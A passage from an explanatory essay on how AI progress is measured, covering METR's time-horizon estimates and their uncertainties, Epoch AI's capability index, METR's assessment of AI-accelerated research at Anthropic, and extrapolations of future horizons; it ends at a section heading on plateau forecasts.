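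The starting year affects the measured growth rate even more than the choice of tasks does. The same set of estimates gives growth of 3.6 or 17 times a year, depending on the starting year. Progress may have sped up around 2024, as the earlier comparison with Epoch AI's index suggests, but a short period also gives more weight to one or two unusual models. METR puts the doubling time since 2023 at 107 to 161 days, and gives no range for the period since 2024.

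### When the tasks run out

METR calculates the uncertainty in a horizon by resampling. It draws task families at random from its own set, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks, and fits the curve again to get a new horizon. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of these horizons form the confidence interval.

These intervals depend on how many tasks there are near and above a model's horizon:

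| Model and task set | Horizon | 95% confidence interval | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, new tasks | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, old tasks | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours | 11.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, new tasks | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, new tasks | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 |

Adding long tasks made the estimate for Opus 4.5 much more precise. Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, and its interval was as wide as Opus 4.5's had been before the tasks were added. It spans 3.6 doublings, more than a year of progress at the recent pace. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, because there are few very long tasks and METR can often only guess how long they take people. Measured human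 times were available for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

A small number of tasks can substantially change a model's estimated time horizon. In a March note, METR recalculated models' time horizons without the 34 tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public. Most changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 12 hours to a little over seven.

Nearly all of the drop came from the five RE-Bench tasks. On one of them, Opus 4.5 had failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also did unusually well on other optimisation tasks. METR suspects that the drop reflects the model's skill at this kind of work rather than contamination, and that it shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

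The wide intervals measure how much a model's horizon might change with a fresh set of tasks. Much of this error is shared, because an unusually easy set would raise every model's horizon. It can therefore still be possible to tell which of two models is better when their intervals are wide. The intervals for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 overlap, but both models did the same tasks, so comparing their results on each task is much more precise than comparing their intervals.

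METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart.

The November update is meant to raise this limit with tasks that take people far longer. In it, Kinniment and colleagues report a doubling time of about 110 days (3.6 months), or roughly tenfold growth a year. That is slower than January's 89 days, but the tasks and models differ, so the difference isn't evidence of a slowdown.

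The title of their update also says that capabilities are getting harder to measure. The human times for most of the new tasks are experts' estimates, and a shared error in them would directly affect the newest horizons. Suppose such an error doubled the newest model's measured horizon but didn't affect those of older models. Over one year, 3.3 measured doublings would really be 2.3, and the true doubling time would be about 157 days instead of 110. Over two years, the same error would change the doubling time only from 110 days to about 130.

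### How much the analysis matters

METR also found a mistake in its own software, which until March 2026 included a setting that penalised steep success curves. The setting made all the curves a little too shallow and lengthened the horizons of the strongest models. Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on those of older models.

METR then tested how much other reasonable choices would change the results:

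| Change | Effect on recent 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| A different set of tasks | Often up to twice as long or half as long |
| A different shape of success curve | Up to 35% shorter |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | 10% to 15% shorter |
| Correction for random errors in human times | About 30% shorter, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |

Most of these changes keep a model's estimated horizon within its published interval. They also mostly lower the estimate, so on these grounds METR's figures for recent models are more likely to be too high than too low.

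The last row of the table concerns errors in task length. People differ a lot in speed, and METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Some tasks will therefore look longer than they are and others shorter. The tasks listed as longest are disproportionately those whose length was overestimated, which makes the horizons of the strongest models too long.

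Nobody can remove the errors from the data, so METR estimated their effect by adding more. It multiplied the task lengths by random factors, recalculated the horizons, and saw how they changed as the errors grew. Extrapolating this trend back to zero error gives the 30%. The range is so wide because the extrapolation is large.

A 30% cut in a time horizon is only about half a doubling. At 89 days per doubling, horizons double 8.2 times in two years. If the newest horizon is half a doubling too long and the oldest is right, horizons doubled 7.7 times in that period, and the true doubling time is 95 days.

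*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a more recent reanalysis, reached much the same conclusion. It carried the uncertainty in how long tasks take humans through from the individual attempts to the doubling time. This made the confidence intervals for horizons 14% wider, but doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The lengths of the horizons were much less certain than their growth rate. If the people METR timed were all slower, or all faster, than typical experts by about as much as one person differs from another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress at the recent pace. The growth rate wouldn't change, because every horizon would be off by the same factor.

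ErnestScribbler also looked at failed human attempts, which METR leaves out. Someone who gives up on a task after six hours would have needed longer than that to finish it, so using only successful attempts tends to make tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If the correction for random errors is about 30%, the two corrections roughly cancel, though nobody has yet applied both at once.

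METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test and that could change the doubling time. If the people who did the longest tasks work twice as fast as those who did the one-hour tasks, a 12-hour task would take the second group 24 hours. A measured rise in the horizon from one hour to 12 would really be a rise from one to 24. The chart would show 3.6 doublings when there had been 4.6, and progress would look slower than it was.

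The bias could also be in the opposite direction. METR reports that the people who attempted its software tasks had more experience than those who attempted its machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. If the longest tasks are mostly in machine learning and cybersecurity, their times may come from slower people. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data that would settle this.

### Whether every doubling is the same size

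Even if human times were measured perfectly, doubling the length of tasks a model can complete might be a big improvement at one length and a small one at another. The main example is the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises with length. Elsewhere it rises fairly steadily. METR fits a straight line between the log-odds of success and the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian let that line bend, with the same bend for all the models.

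In its January note on limitations, METR wrote that a flexible curve would be better than the logistic one, but that it had kept the simpler formula partly so that readers could understand it. METR later tried fitting a separate flexible curve to each model, and these did no better than the logistic curve. Nguyen and Fithian think a single shared curve works because it draws on all the models at once. On all 12 of their measures, the shared curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than METR's best method did.

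Where difficulty barely rises with length, a horizon becomes very sensitive to small changes in ability. If a model's log-odds of success go up by some amount on every task, its horizon is multiplied by

exp(gain in log-odds / β)

where β is the steepness of the success curve. Take a gain of 0.35, the size of the last improvement on SWE-bench Verified. With β at 1, the horizon grows by 42%. With β at 0.1, the same gain makes it 33 times longer. The flat stretch in METR's data is not that extreme or that long, but a model can still cross it quickly without having improved much.

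This probably helps explain why the January revision changed GPT-4's horizon so much. The old estimate of 8.5 minutes and the new one of 3.6 minutes are both in the flat stretch, where a slightly different mix of tasks can shift the 50% point a long way.

Most of the improvement from the shared curve was for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of these models, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals, but the two methods nearly agree on the strongest models. The finding makes the jump from minutes to half an hour less reliable as evidence of fast progress, but it barely affects the more recent part of the chart.

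Nguyen and Fithian's most surprising result is that METR's line seems to track steady growth in ability at its tasks very well, even where the number of minutes attached to it is off. Besides the horizons, their method estimates each model's ability, a number with no units. When they rescaled these abilities and plotted them against METR's horizons, the two sets of points were almost identical, with a correlation close to 1. They don't dispute the exponential growth, and their fitting doesn't use release dates.

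Gregory Lewis makes a more general objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026). Calling one model a big leap and another a small step requires a scale on which each added unit means the same amount of improvement, just as each added degree means the same rise in temperature. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property, since they all measure something related to capability, and equal gains on such a measure can reflect unequal gains in capability.

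Lewis is right that "exponential" is partly a matter of units. If ability, measured in log-odds, rises steadily and task difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time humans need, the horizon in hours grows exponentially. Both descriptions fit the same passes and failures, though the second sounds more alarming. The claim that this year's progress was twice last year's depends on the choice of units, but a forecast that models will soon do ten-hour tasks of a certain kind doesn't, and people can check that forecast.

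### Objections to the tasks and the baselines

Witkin argues against a conclusion that many readers draw from the chart, that models are improving so fast that they may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR doesn't draw that conclusion. It says an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, partly because nearly all the tasks METR tests are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity.

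The two sides therefore agree on much of what a horizon means and mainly dispute the trend. Defenders of the trend often cite METR's study of other fields, which found similar exponential growth, with horizons at different levels. If many benchmarks built in different ways all show the same pattern, a flaw in one of them is unlikely to be the cause.

Witkin rejects this argument in a comment on Transformer's website. Witkin says the other benchmarks share many of the faults of METR's, and some are worse. Many of their figures for how long tasks take humans are guesses by the people who labelled the tasks, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train their models intensively for all of these benchmarks. If so, the agreement between benchmarks is weak evidence, because the same errors could produce the same pattern in all of them.

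The three faults affect the trend to different degrees. Guessed task times stay the same from one model to the next, so they distort the slope only if the guesses get better or worse as tasks get longer. Unrealistic tasks mostly inflate the level of measured ability, not its growth, and success rates rose about as fast on the messier half of METR's shorter tasks as on the cleaner half. Training aimed at benchmarks is more serious because it can increase with every generation, and nobody outside the companies can measure it. The best check is work that nobody designed as a benchmark. OpenAI's figures for its own researchers' tasks suggest a similar pace at a 50% success rate, although Naam finds a much slower one at 80%.

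A single horizon for "AI" means very little unless we know what kind of work it refers to. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the horizon in one field is 1,000 times longer than in another, and both double every 110 days, the second field is three years behind the first.

In some fields, even a time horizon measured separately for that field may be meaningless. When METR looked at questions about videos, the time people needed was a poor predictor of whether a model would succeed. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a study by Mertens and colleagues that found only a weak link between human time and model success across a broad range of labour-market tasks. Researchers can still fit a curve to such data and find where it crosses 50%, but the curve is nearly flat, so a small improvement can move the crossing point from minutes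 to days. Another measure of difficulty might work better in such fields, and Nguyen and Fithian suggest that robotics could be one of them. They also see no guarantee that human time will remain closely linked to difficulty for software tasks longer than 30 hours.

People have also criticised METR's statistics. In the discussion of *how to game the metr plot* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter said there wasn't enough data for reliable conclusions, because the interval for Opus 4.5's horizon then ran from under two hours to over 20. Another replied that the exponential trend doesn't depend on the logistic curve, because it also appears with many other curves. Both are right, since the first comment is about one model's horizon and the reply is about the slope across many models. METR's later tests support the reply. For Opus 4.6, the model most sensitive to the choice of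 curve, reasonable curves gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5, or 0.6 doublings.

Some critics think the chart understates progress. People also fail more often as tasks get longer, so succeeding half the time on a 30-hour task may be more than a skilled person could manage. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues for comparing models with people's success rates instead of METR's fixed percentages, which it concludes probably underestimate the rate of progress.

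The figure in that title is about 845,000 years, which shows how unstable such a comparison can be. If a model's success rate falls with task length about as slowly as people's does, the two curves can cross almost anywhere. The post's author accepts that the horizons are very sensitive to the human data and that METR needs better baselines. For a fair comparison, METR would have to record how often skilled people fail at long tasks when they are really trying to finish, but it has timed people on very few long tasks.

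## Combining many benchmarks into one index

A capability index is a single number for each model, estimated statistically from the model's results on many benchmarks. Unlike a time horizon, it doesn't depend on how long tasks take humans. Those times are expensive to collect, and for the longest tasks they are mostly guesses. The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates with the method from Ho and colleagues' *Rosetta Stone* paper.

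Most benchmarks saturate within a few years, so no single benchmark can compare models released many years apart. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero, although GPT-2 is much better. On WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right. But models released around the same time often have scores on the same benchmarks, and these overlaps can link the oldest models to the newest.

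### Three models and two tests

The index applies the logistic relation to whole benchmarks, with a steepness, α, for each one:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(ability − difficulty)))

If a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, α is high, and a small gain in ability raises the score a lot. If the tasks range from very easy to very hard, α is low.

Here are three invented models. Old and New have never taken the same test:

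| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | not tested |
| Middle | 88% | 27% |
| New | not tested | 73% |

Suppose both tests have a steepness of 1. On the easy test, the log-odds are 0 for Old and about 2 for Middle, so Middle is 2 units ahead of Old. On the hard test, they are −1 for Middle and 1 for New, so New is 2 units ahead of Middle and therefore 4 units ahead of Old. We can also predict the missing scores: about 98% for New on the easy test and 5% for Old on the hard one.

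The weak point is the steepness, which the four scores in the table can't determine. If the hard test had a steepness of 2, the same scores would fit equally well, but New would be only 1 unit ahead of Middle and 3 ahead of Old. Giving Old the hard test would help distinguish the two versions, because the formula predicts a score of 4.7% with the original steepness and 0.7% with a steepness of 2. On a test with 500 tasks, that is about 24 passes versus 3.

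More overlap therefore makes the links more secure, so Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. That left 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They then estimated the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduced those scores. The estimates are least reliable for the newest benchmarks, on which nearly every model still does badly. Ho and colleagues think their method probably makes these benchmarks look harder than they are.

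Combining benchmarks partly averages out faults in individual benchmarks, such as a leaked answer key, but not faults that most of them share. Many of the scores also come from outside sources that used different scaffolds.

A single number also hides what each model is good at. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall ability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

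### What fixes the zero and the unit

Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because only the gap between ability and difficulty matters. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every steepness also leaves them unchanged. The data therefore can't determine the scale's zero point or unit, so whoever builds the index has to choose them.

Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0 and its steepness to 1, so under their formula a one-unit gain in ability lifts a model from 50% to 73% on WinoGrande. GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65 on this scale and Claude 2 has 1.40, but it is meaningless to say that GPT-5 is 1.9 times as capable, just as 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. Epoch AI's public index uses a different zero and unit, and puts GPT-5 at about 150.

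### What a year of progress is worth

The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5, at 2.09, and GPT-5. The rise was close to a straight line, even though the method doesn't use release dates.

To make the units easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues matched abilities to METR's time horizons:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

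For GPT-5 this gives about three hours, compared with the 214 minutes METR measured in January. A yearly gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, so the horizon doubles about every 4.1 months. The paper's main text gives about 5 months, but a footnote with this calculation gives 4. The confidence interval for the yearly gain corresponds to doubling times of 3.4 to 5.0 months.

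Ho and colleagues fitted the conversion to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where it accounted for 85% of the variation in log horizons. The typical single benchmark accounted for 62%. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified were less accurate than assigning every model the same average horizon.

An error of only 0.1 units in ability changes the time horizon by about 45%, and the conversion is even less certain for models beyond the range of the original data. Naam used horizons estimated from the index in the comparison with OpenAI's and Google's own work, so part of those very large gaps could come from the conversion.

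### Detecting a change of slope

The simplest model of a change in pace is a line with one bend:

ability = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − t₀)

Ability rises by b a year before the date t₀ and by b + c a year afterwards. If c equals b, the pace of progress has doubled.

A line with a bend always fits past data at least as well as a straight one, because the bend can be set to zero. A better fit alone is therefore weak evidence of a bend. To test for one, Epoch AI fits several candidate curves to part of the data and compares how well each predicts the rest. On three of four measures, including ECI and METR's 50% time horizon, it found strong evidence that progress had sped up. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, seem to have caused the speedup.

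According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. This trend is hard to see from one release to the next. The pace was 23 points a year from o1-mini to o1, 7 from o1 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 55 from Gemini 2.5 Pro to o3. The 90% interval for o1-mini's score alone is 5 points wide, which is over four months of progress at 14 points a year.

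A bend in the trend is also easy to confuse with a one-time jump. Suppose a company's models improve by 15 points a year, and then a much larger model adds an extra 14 points at once. The index rises by 29 points that year, and a line drawn through the year's results may look nearly twice as steep. But the underlying pace hasn't changed, and the next year's gain would be 15 points again.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

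This problem matters for a striking recent claim about the speed of AI progress. METR staff spent eleven weeks from August to October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They examined internal data on models, computing, staff and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR published its assessment on 5 November.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. They use AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index:

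| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR's overall judgement is wider than the confidence interval. It would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3.

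METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If that's right and the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, it would be about 1.2 without AI's help. METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in the computing used to train models, but thinks other non-AI factors probably contributed in late 2025.

Readers can't check this attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it said this information could help other AI developers. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic. It acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future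 access to companies.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress requires speeding up the researchers themselves by far more than twofold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

Progress comes from both more training compute and better methods. If each normally contributes half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. If methods normally contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Because it's uncertain how much of the acceleration is due to AI, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

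Better methods also require experiments, which need computing as well as labour. If the two are equally important and only labour increases, progress grows with the square root of labour. Improving methods 2 to 3 times as fast would then take 4 to 9 times as much labour. This requirement keeps rising as the easier discoveries run out, and Cotra estimates it at roughly 10 times today.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which seems to fit. But the developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, so I don't put much weight on the match.

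### Other explanations for the bend

The refitted charts in *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (dprkay, 2026), show how hard it is to tell a change in a trend's pace from a one-time jump. METR's chart shows Anthropic's models gaining about 29 points a year since October 2025. The data also fit quite well with a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger class of model, followed by a pace about 1.6 times the old one. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently reached twice the old one.

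A jump with no change of pace fits much less well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could support that story, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI.)

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposes a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. By this account, the overall speed-up of 2024 came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's didn't speed up until late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled once. Anthropic may therefore have got the same boost as OpenAI from large-scale training of reasoning models, only later. If so, Anthropic's AI agents needn't have contributed much to its speed-up.

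This explanation fits the public data well. It would also help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes all developers, since OpenAI's models were already improving at the faster pace during most of the earlier period. It is partly compatible with METR's view that non-AI factors mattered in late 2025. A one-off boost from a new training method should leave Anthropic on a steeper but straight line, whereas growing help from AI could keep making the line steeper. That growing help should also speed up OpenAI a second time, because its researchers use agents heavily too.

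### MCI and pretraining loss

METR's update of 20 November, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes an index called MCI alongside the time horizon, and an appendix describes how METR models it. An index generally suits very long tasks because their difficulty can be estimated from which models pass them, while a time horizon requires knowing how long the tasks take people. But an index, like a time horizon, needs tasks that the best models fail.

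Pretraining loss tracks progress without benchmark tasks. It measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches the model skills such as writing code. OpenAI published its loss trend in November, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded with Anthropic's. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it to set limits on AI development. Loss is a poor test of whether progress has sped up recently, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, which probably caused much of the change.

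### Whether the steps are equal

Lewis objects that the steps on any measure of AI capability aren't equal, and this applies to the index too. Lewis compares the index to IQ. The designers of IQ tests chose a scale on which the steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal, but that doesn't make them equal increases in intelligence.

In the index, the equal steps come from the logistic curve. Other S-shaped curves are possible, and they can turn the same scores into a different story. Suppose four successive models score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on one benchmark. The table shows the gain in ability at each step under three standard curves:

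| Curve | First step | Second step | Third step | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Steady |
| Complementary log-log | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.36 | Slowing down |
| Log-log | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.96 | Speeding up |

The second curve approaches 100% more abruptly than the logistic one, so gaining the last few points of a score takes a smaller increase in ability. The third approaches 0% more abruptly instead.

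Lewis considers the choice of curve a fairly minor problem for the broad trend and worries more about the benchmarks themselves. Benchmarks are designed to separate the models of the day, so they change as the models do. The index could correct for new benchmarks that cover a wider or narrower range of ability than old ones, but only if every benchmark's curve had the same basic shape. Without that assumption, the scores determine the order of the models but not the distances between them. Lewis therefore suspects that the 2024 speed-up could be a measurement error that ECI and time horizons share.

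The best reply is to compare how long different developers take to cover the same range of the scale. If one company takes a year to get from GPT-4.5's level to GPT-5's, and another takes six months, the second is faster over that range. Stretching or squeezing the scale can't change this, because both companies start and finish at the same levels.

We can use the same idea to test whether a faulty scale caused the two bends that nostalgebraist describes. If OpenAI's line bent in 2024 because the scale is stretched above o1-mini's level, Anthropic's line should have bent when its models passed that level. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it in February 2025, with an ability of 2.22 against o1-mini's 2.16, but Anthropic's line didn't bend until late that year. If new benchmarks had caused the bends, both lines should have bent at about the same time. So a faulty scale can't easily explain both bends,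 though the data are noisy and the gap between those two models is small.

This is decent evidence that the pace changed, but not that it doubled. Lewis's objection still applies to the size of the change, which matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, but METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides of 2, even if we accept the scale.

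### Which conclusions need only a ranking

Many useful conclusions don't depend on equal steps at all:

| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| One model is better than another | A ranking |
| The best models are still improving | A ranking and release dates |
| One developer is six months behind another | A ranking and release dates |
| One developer covered the same stretch faster than another | A ranking and release dates |
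| This release was a bigger leap than the last one | Equal steps |
| Progress is twice as fast as before | Equal steps |
| The index will keep rising in a straight line | Equal steps, if the line is to mean steady progress in ability |

An index can rank models wrongly, and its ranking may not hold for a particular job. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch AI's index but were 17 points apart on Epoch staff's own tasks.

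An unreleased Anthropic model scores 186.3 on AECI, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026). Converting that lead into months requires assuming a pace of progress. It is about three months at 29 points a year, but more than five at the pace before October 2025. Once a public model reaches the same level, we can use the ranking to count the months between the two models without assuming a pace.

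## Extending the trend into the future

To extend a time-horizon trend, we need a starting horizon, a doubling time, and an assumption that the doubling time will hold. The calculation is short:

future horizon = starting horizon × 2^(months ahead / doubling time in months)

METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, was about 4.8 hours. The table shows what twelve months of growth would do to that figure at three doubling times, and when the horizon would reach a month of full-time work, or 167 hours:

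| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Growth in 12 months | Horizon in November 2026 | Reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's original trend since 2019 | 3.3 times | 15.8 hours | November 2028 |
| 4 months | Roughly METR's trend since 2023 | 8 times | 38.5 hours | August 2027 |
| 3.6 months | METR's update of November 2026 | 10.1 times | 48.6 hours | June 2027 |

Going from 4.8 to 167 hours takes 5.1 doublings, so the wait is 5.1 times the doubling time.

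An error in the starting horizon matters less in the long run than an error in the doubling time. If the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 9.6 hours, every forecast horizon doubles and every forecast date moves one doubling time earlier, however far ahead we look. But the gap between forecasts that use doubling times of 7 months and 3.6 months keeps growing, from a factor of 3 after one year to 29 after three.

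The past doubling time is known more precisely than the starting horizon. If the doubling time is 110 days, an error of 10% either way, which is more than ErnestScribbler found in any version of the analysis, would mean that horizons grow 8 to 13 times in a year. By contrast, the confidence interval for Opus 4.5's first horizon estimate ran from under 2 hours to over 20. With a four-month doubling time, that range becomes about 15 to 165 hours a year later. These calculations don't show that the pace will continue, and any drift in the benchmark's errors would also distort the forecast.

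### Checking the projections against later models

Claude Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. Starting from the 5.3 hours that METR measured for Opus 4.5 on its revised tasks, the three doubling times predict 6.8, 8.1 and 8.5 hours for Opus 4.6. METR measured 12 hours, but the confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours includes all three predictions. Ten weeks is too short to tell the three doubling times apart.

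Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a better starting point for testing the trend. It had a one-hour horizon in February 2025 and came out just over 11 months before Opus 4.6. A seven-month doubling time predicts a horizon of 3.1 hours for Opus 4.6, a four-month doubling time predicts 7.2 hours, and a 3.6-month doubling time predicts 9 hours. The seven-month prediction is about a quarter of the measured horizon and falls outside the confidence interval. METR published the seven-month trend in March 2025, before Opus 4.6 came out, so the trend failed as a forecast. METR also used it to predict that AI could automate many month-long software tasks within five years, which now looks cautious.

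After February 2026, METR's tasks could no longer measure the best models precisely, so the November forecasts of 15.8, 38.5 and 48.6 hours are hard to check directly. The update by Kinniment and colleagues supports the fastest of the three, but the 3.6-month figure comes from that same update, so it wasn't predicted in advance.

### How the starting year changes the answer

Here are the three doubling times from METR's January 2026 revision, applied to the 5.3 hours for Opus 4.5:

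| Models in the trend | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 250 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 91 hours | 1,570 hours |

After two years, the forecasts range from under two working weeks to about nine working months.

A long trend may include a period when AI companies trained their models quite differently. A short trend is more relevant if the pace of progress has changed, but misleading if there was only a one-time jump.

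GPT-4's horizon was only a few minutes in 2023, so trends that begin in 2023 or 2024 include the easy stretch below 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian found. Including it makes these trends steeper.

We can leave out the easy stretch by starting with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon was already an hour. Between that model and Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 97 days. This calculation uses only two models, and one of their horizons is very uncertain, but it suggests that the easy stretch doesn't explain the recent pace. A doubling time of three to four months is therefore a better basis for a one-year forecast than seven months.

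### Curves that agree at first

So far the doubling time has been constant, which makes the growth exponential. Growth could also be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the last, or it could follow an S-curve and level off. The table extends Opus 4.5's 4.8 hours along four invented curves, all with an initial doubling time of about four months:

| Curve | After 4 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
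|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | 9.6 hours | 38.5 hours | 308 hours | 2,470 hours |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 9.6 hours | 50 hours | 2,000 hours | 18 million hours |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours | 9.6 hours | 37 hours | 237 hours | 713 hours |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours | 9.2 hours | 29 hours | 76 hours | 96 hours |

After four months, the two S-curves differ by about 4%, though one has a ceiling ten times as high. METR's measurements are far too imprecise to show such a difference. METR's main argument against fitting an S-curve early is that the first part of the curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. METR also says it has seen no evidence of a slowdown.

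The second row has a different problem. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, because infinitely many doublings fit into that period (4 + 3.6 + 3.24 and so on adds up to 40). An infinite horizon could simply mean that human time no longer limits what the model can do.

Cotra points out that debugging one failing test is almost impossible to split among several people, but a month-long software project divides much more easily. If very long projects are mostly collections of shorter tasks, agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks might keep making progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding all of it, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

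*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* forecasts faster progress using a different measure, the length of the longest task at which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. It finds that this length doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period, and forecasts that models will match people on tasks of all lengths in roughly 2026 or 2027. Like the horizon of 444 billion minutes, this measure is extremely sensitive to the human data.

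The four curves that fit METR's actual data about equally well in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* give these dates for two very long 50% horizons, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law, here slightly faster than exponential | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
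| Quadratic, faster than exponential | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

The three growing curves reach a one-month horizon within ten months of each other, so the choice among them matters fairly little for the next year or two. It matters far more for the 125-year horizon, which some forecasters have linked to fully automated coding. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a fixed date, and found no information in the data about when that date would be.

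Thomas Kwa of METR replied that a steady exponential or a slightly faster power law would probably fit best with data going back to 2019. Moss then added the older models, but the curves still fit about equally well, and none of them matched a visible bend in the data closely.

The one-month dates only make sense if a month means about 730 hours, counting nights and weekends. Going from a working month to a calendar month takes another 2.1 doublings, or nearly eight months at the recent pace.

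Ho and colleagues also seem to use round-the-clock time. They extended their capability index to October 2028 and got a score of about 4.4, which they translate into a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their formula converts 4.4 to about 1,900 hours, which would be 48 working weeks.

### The forecast of a plateau

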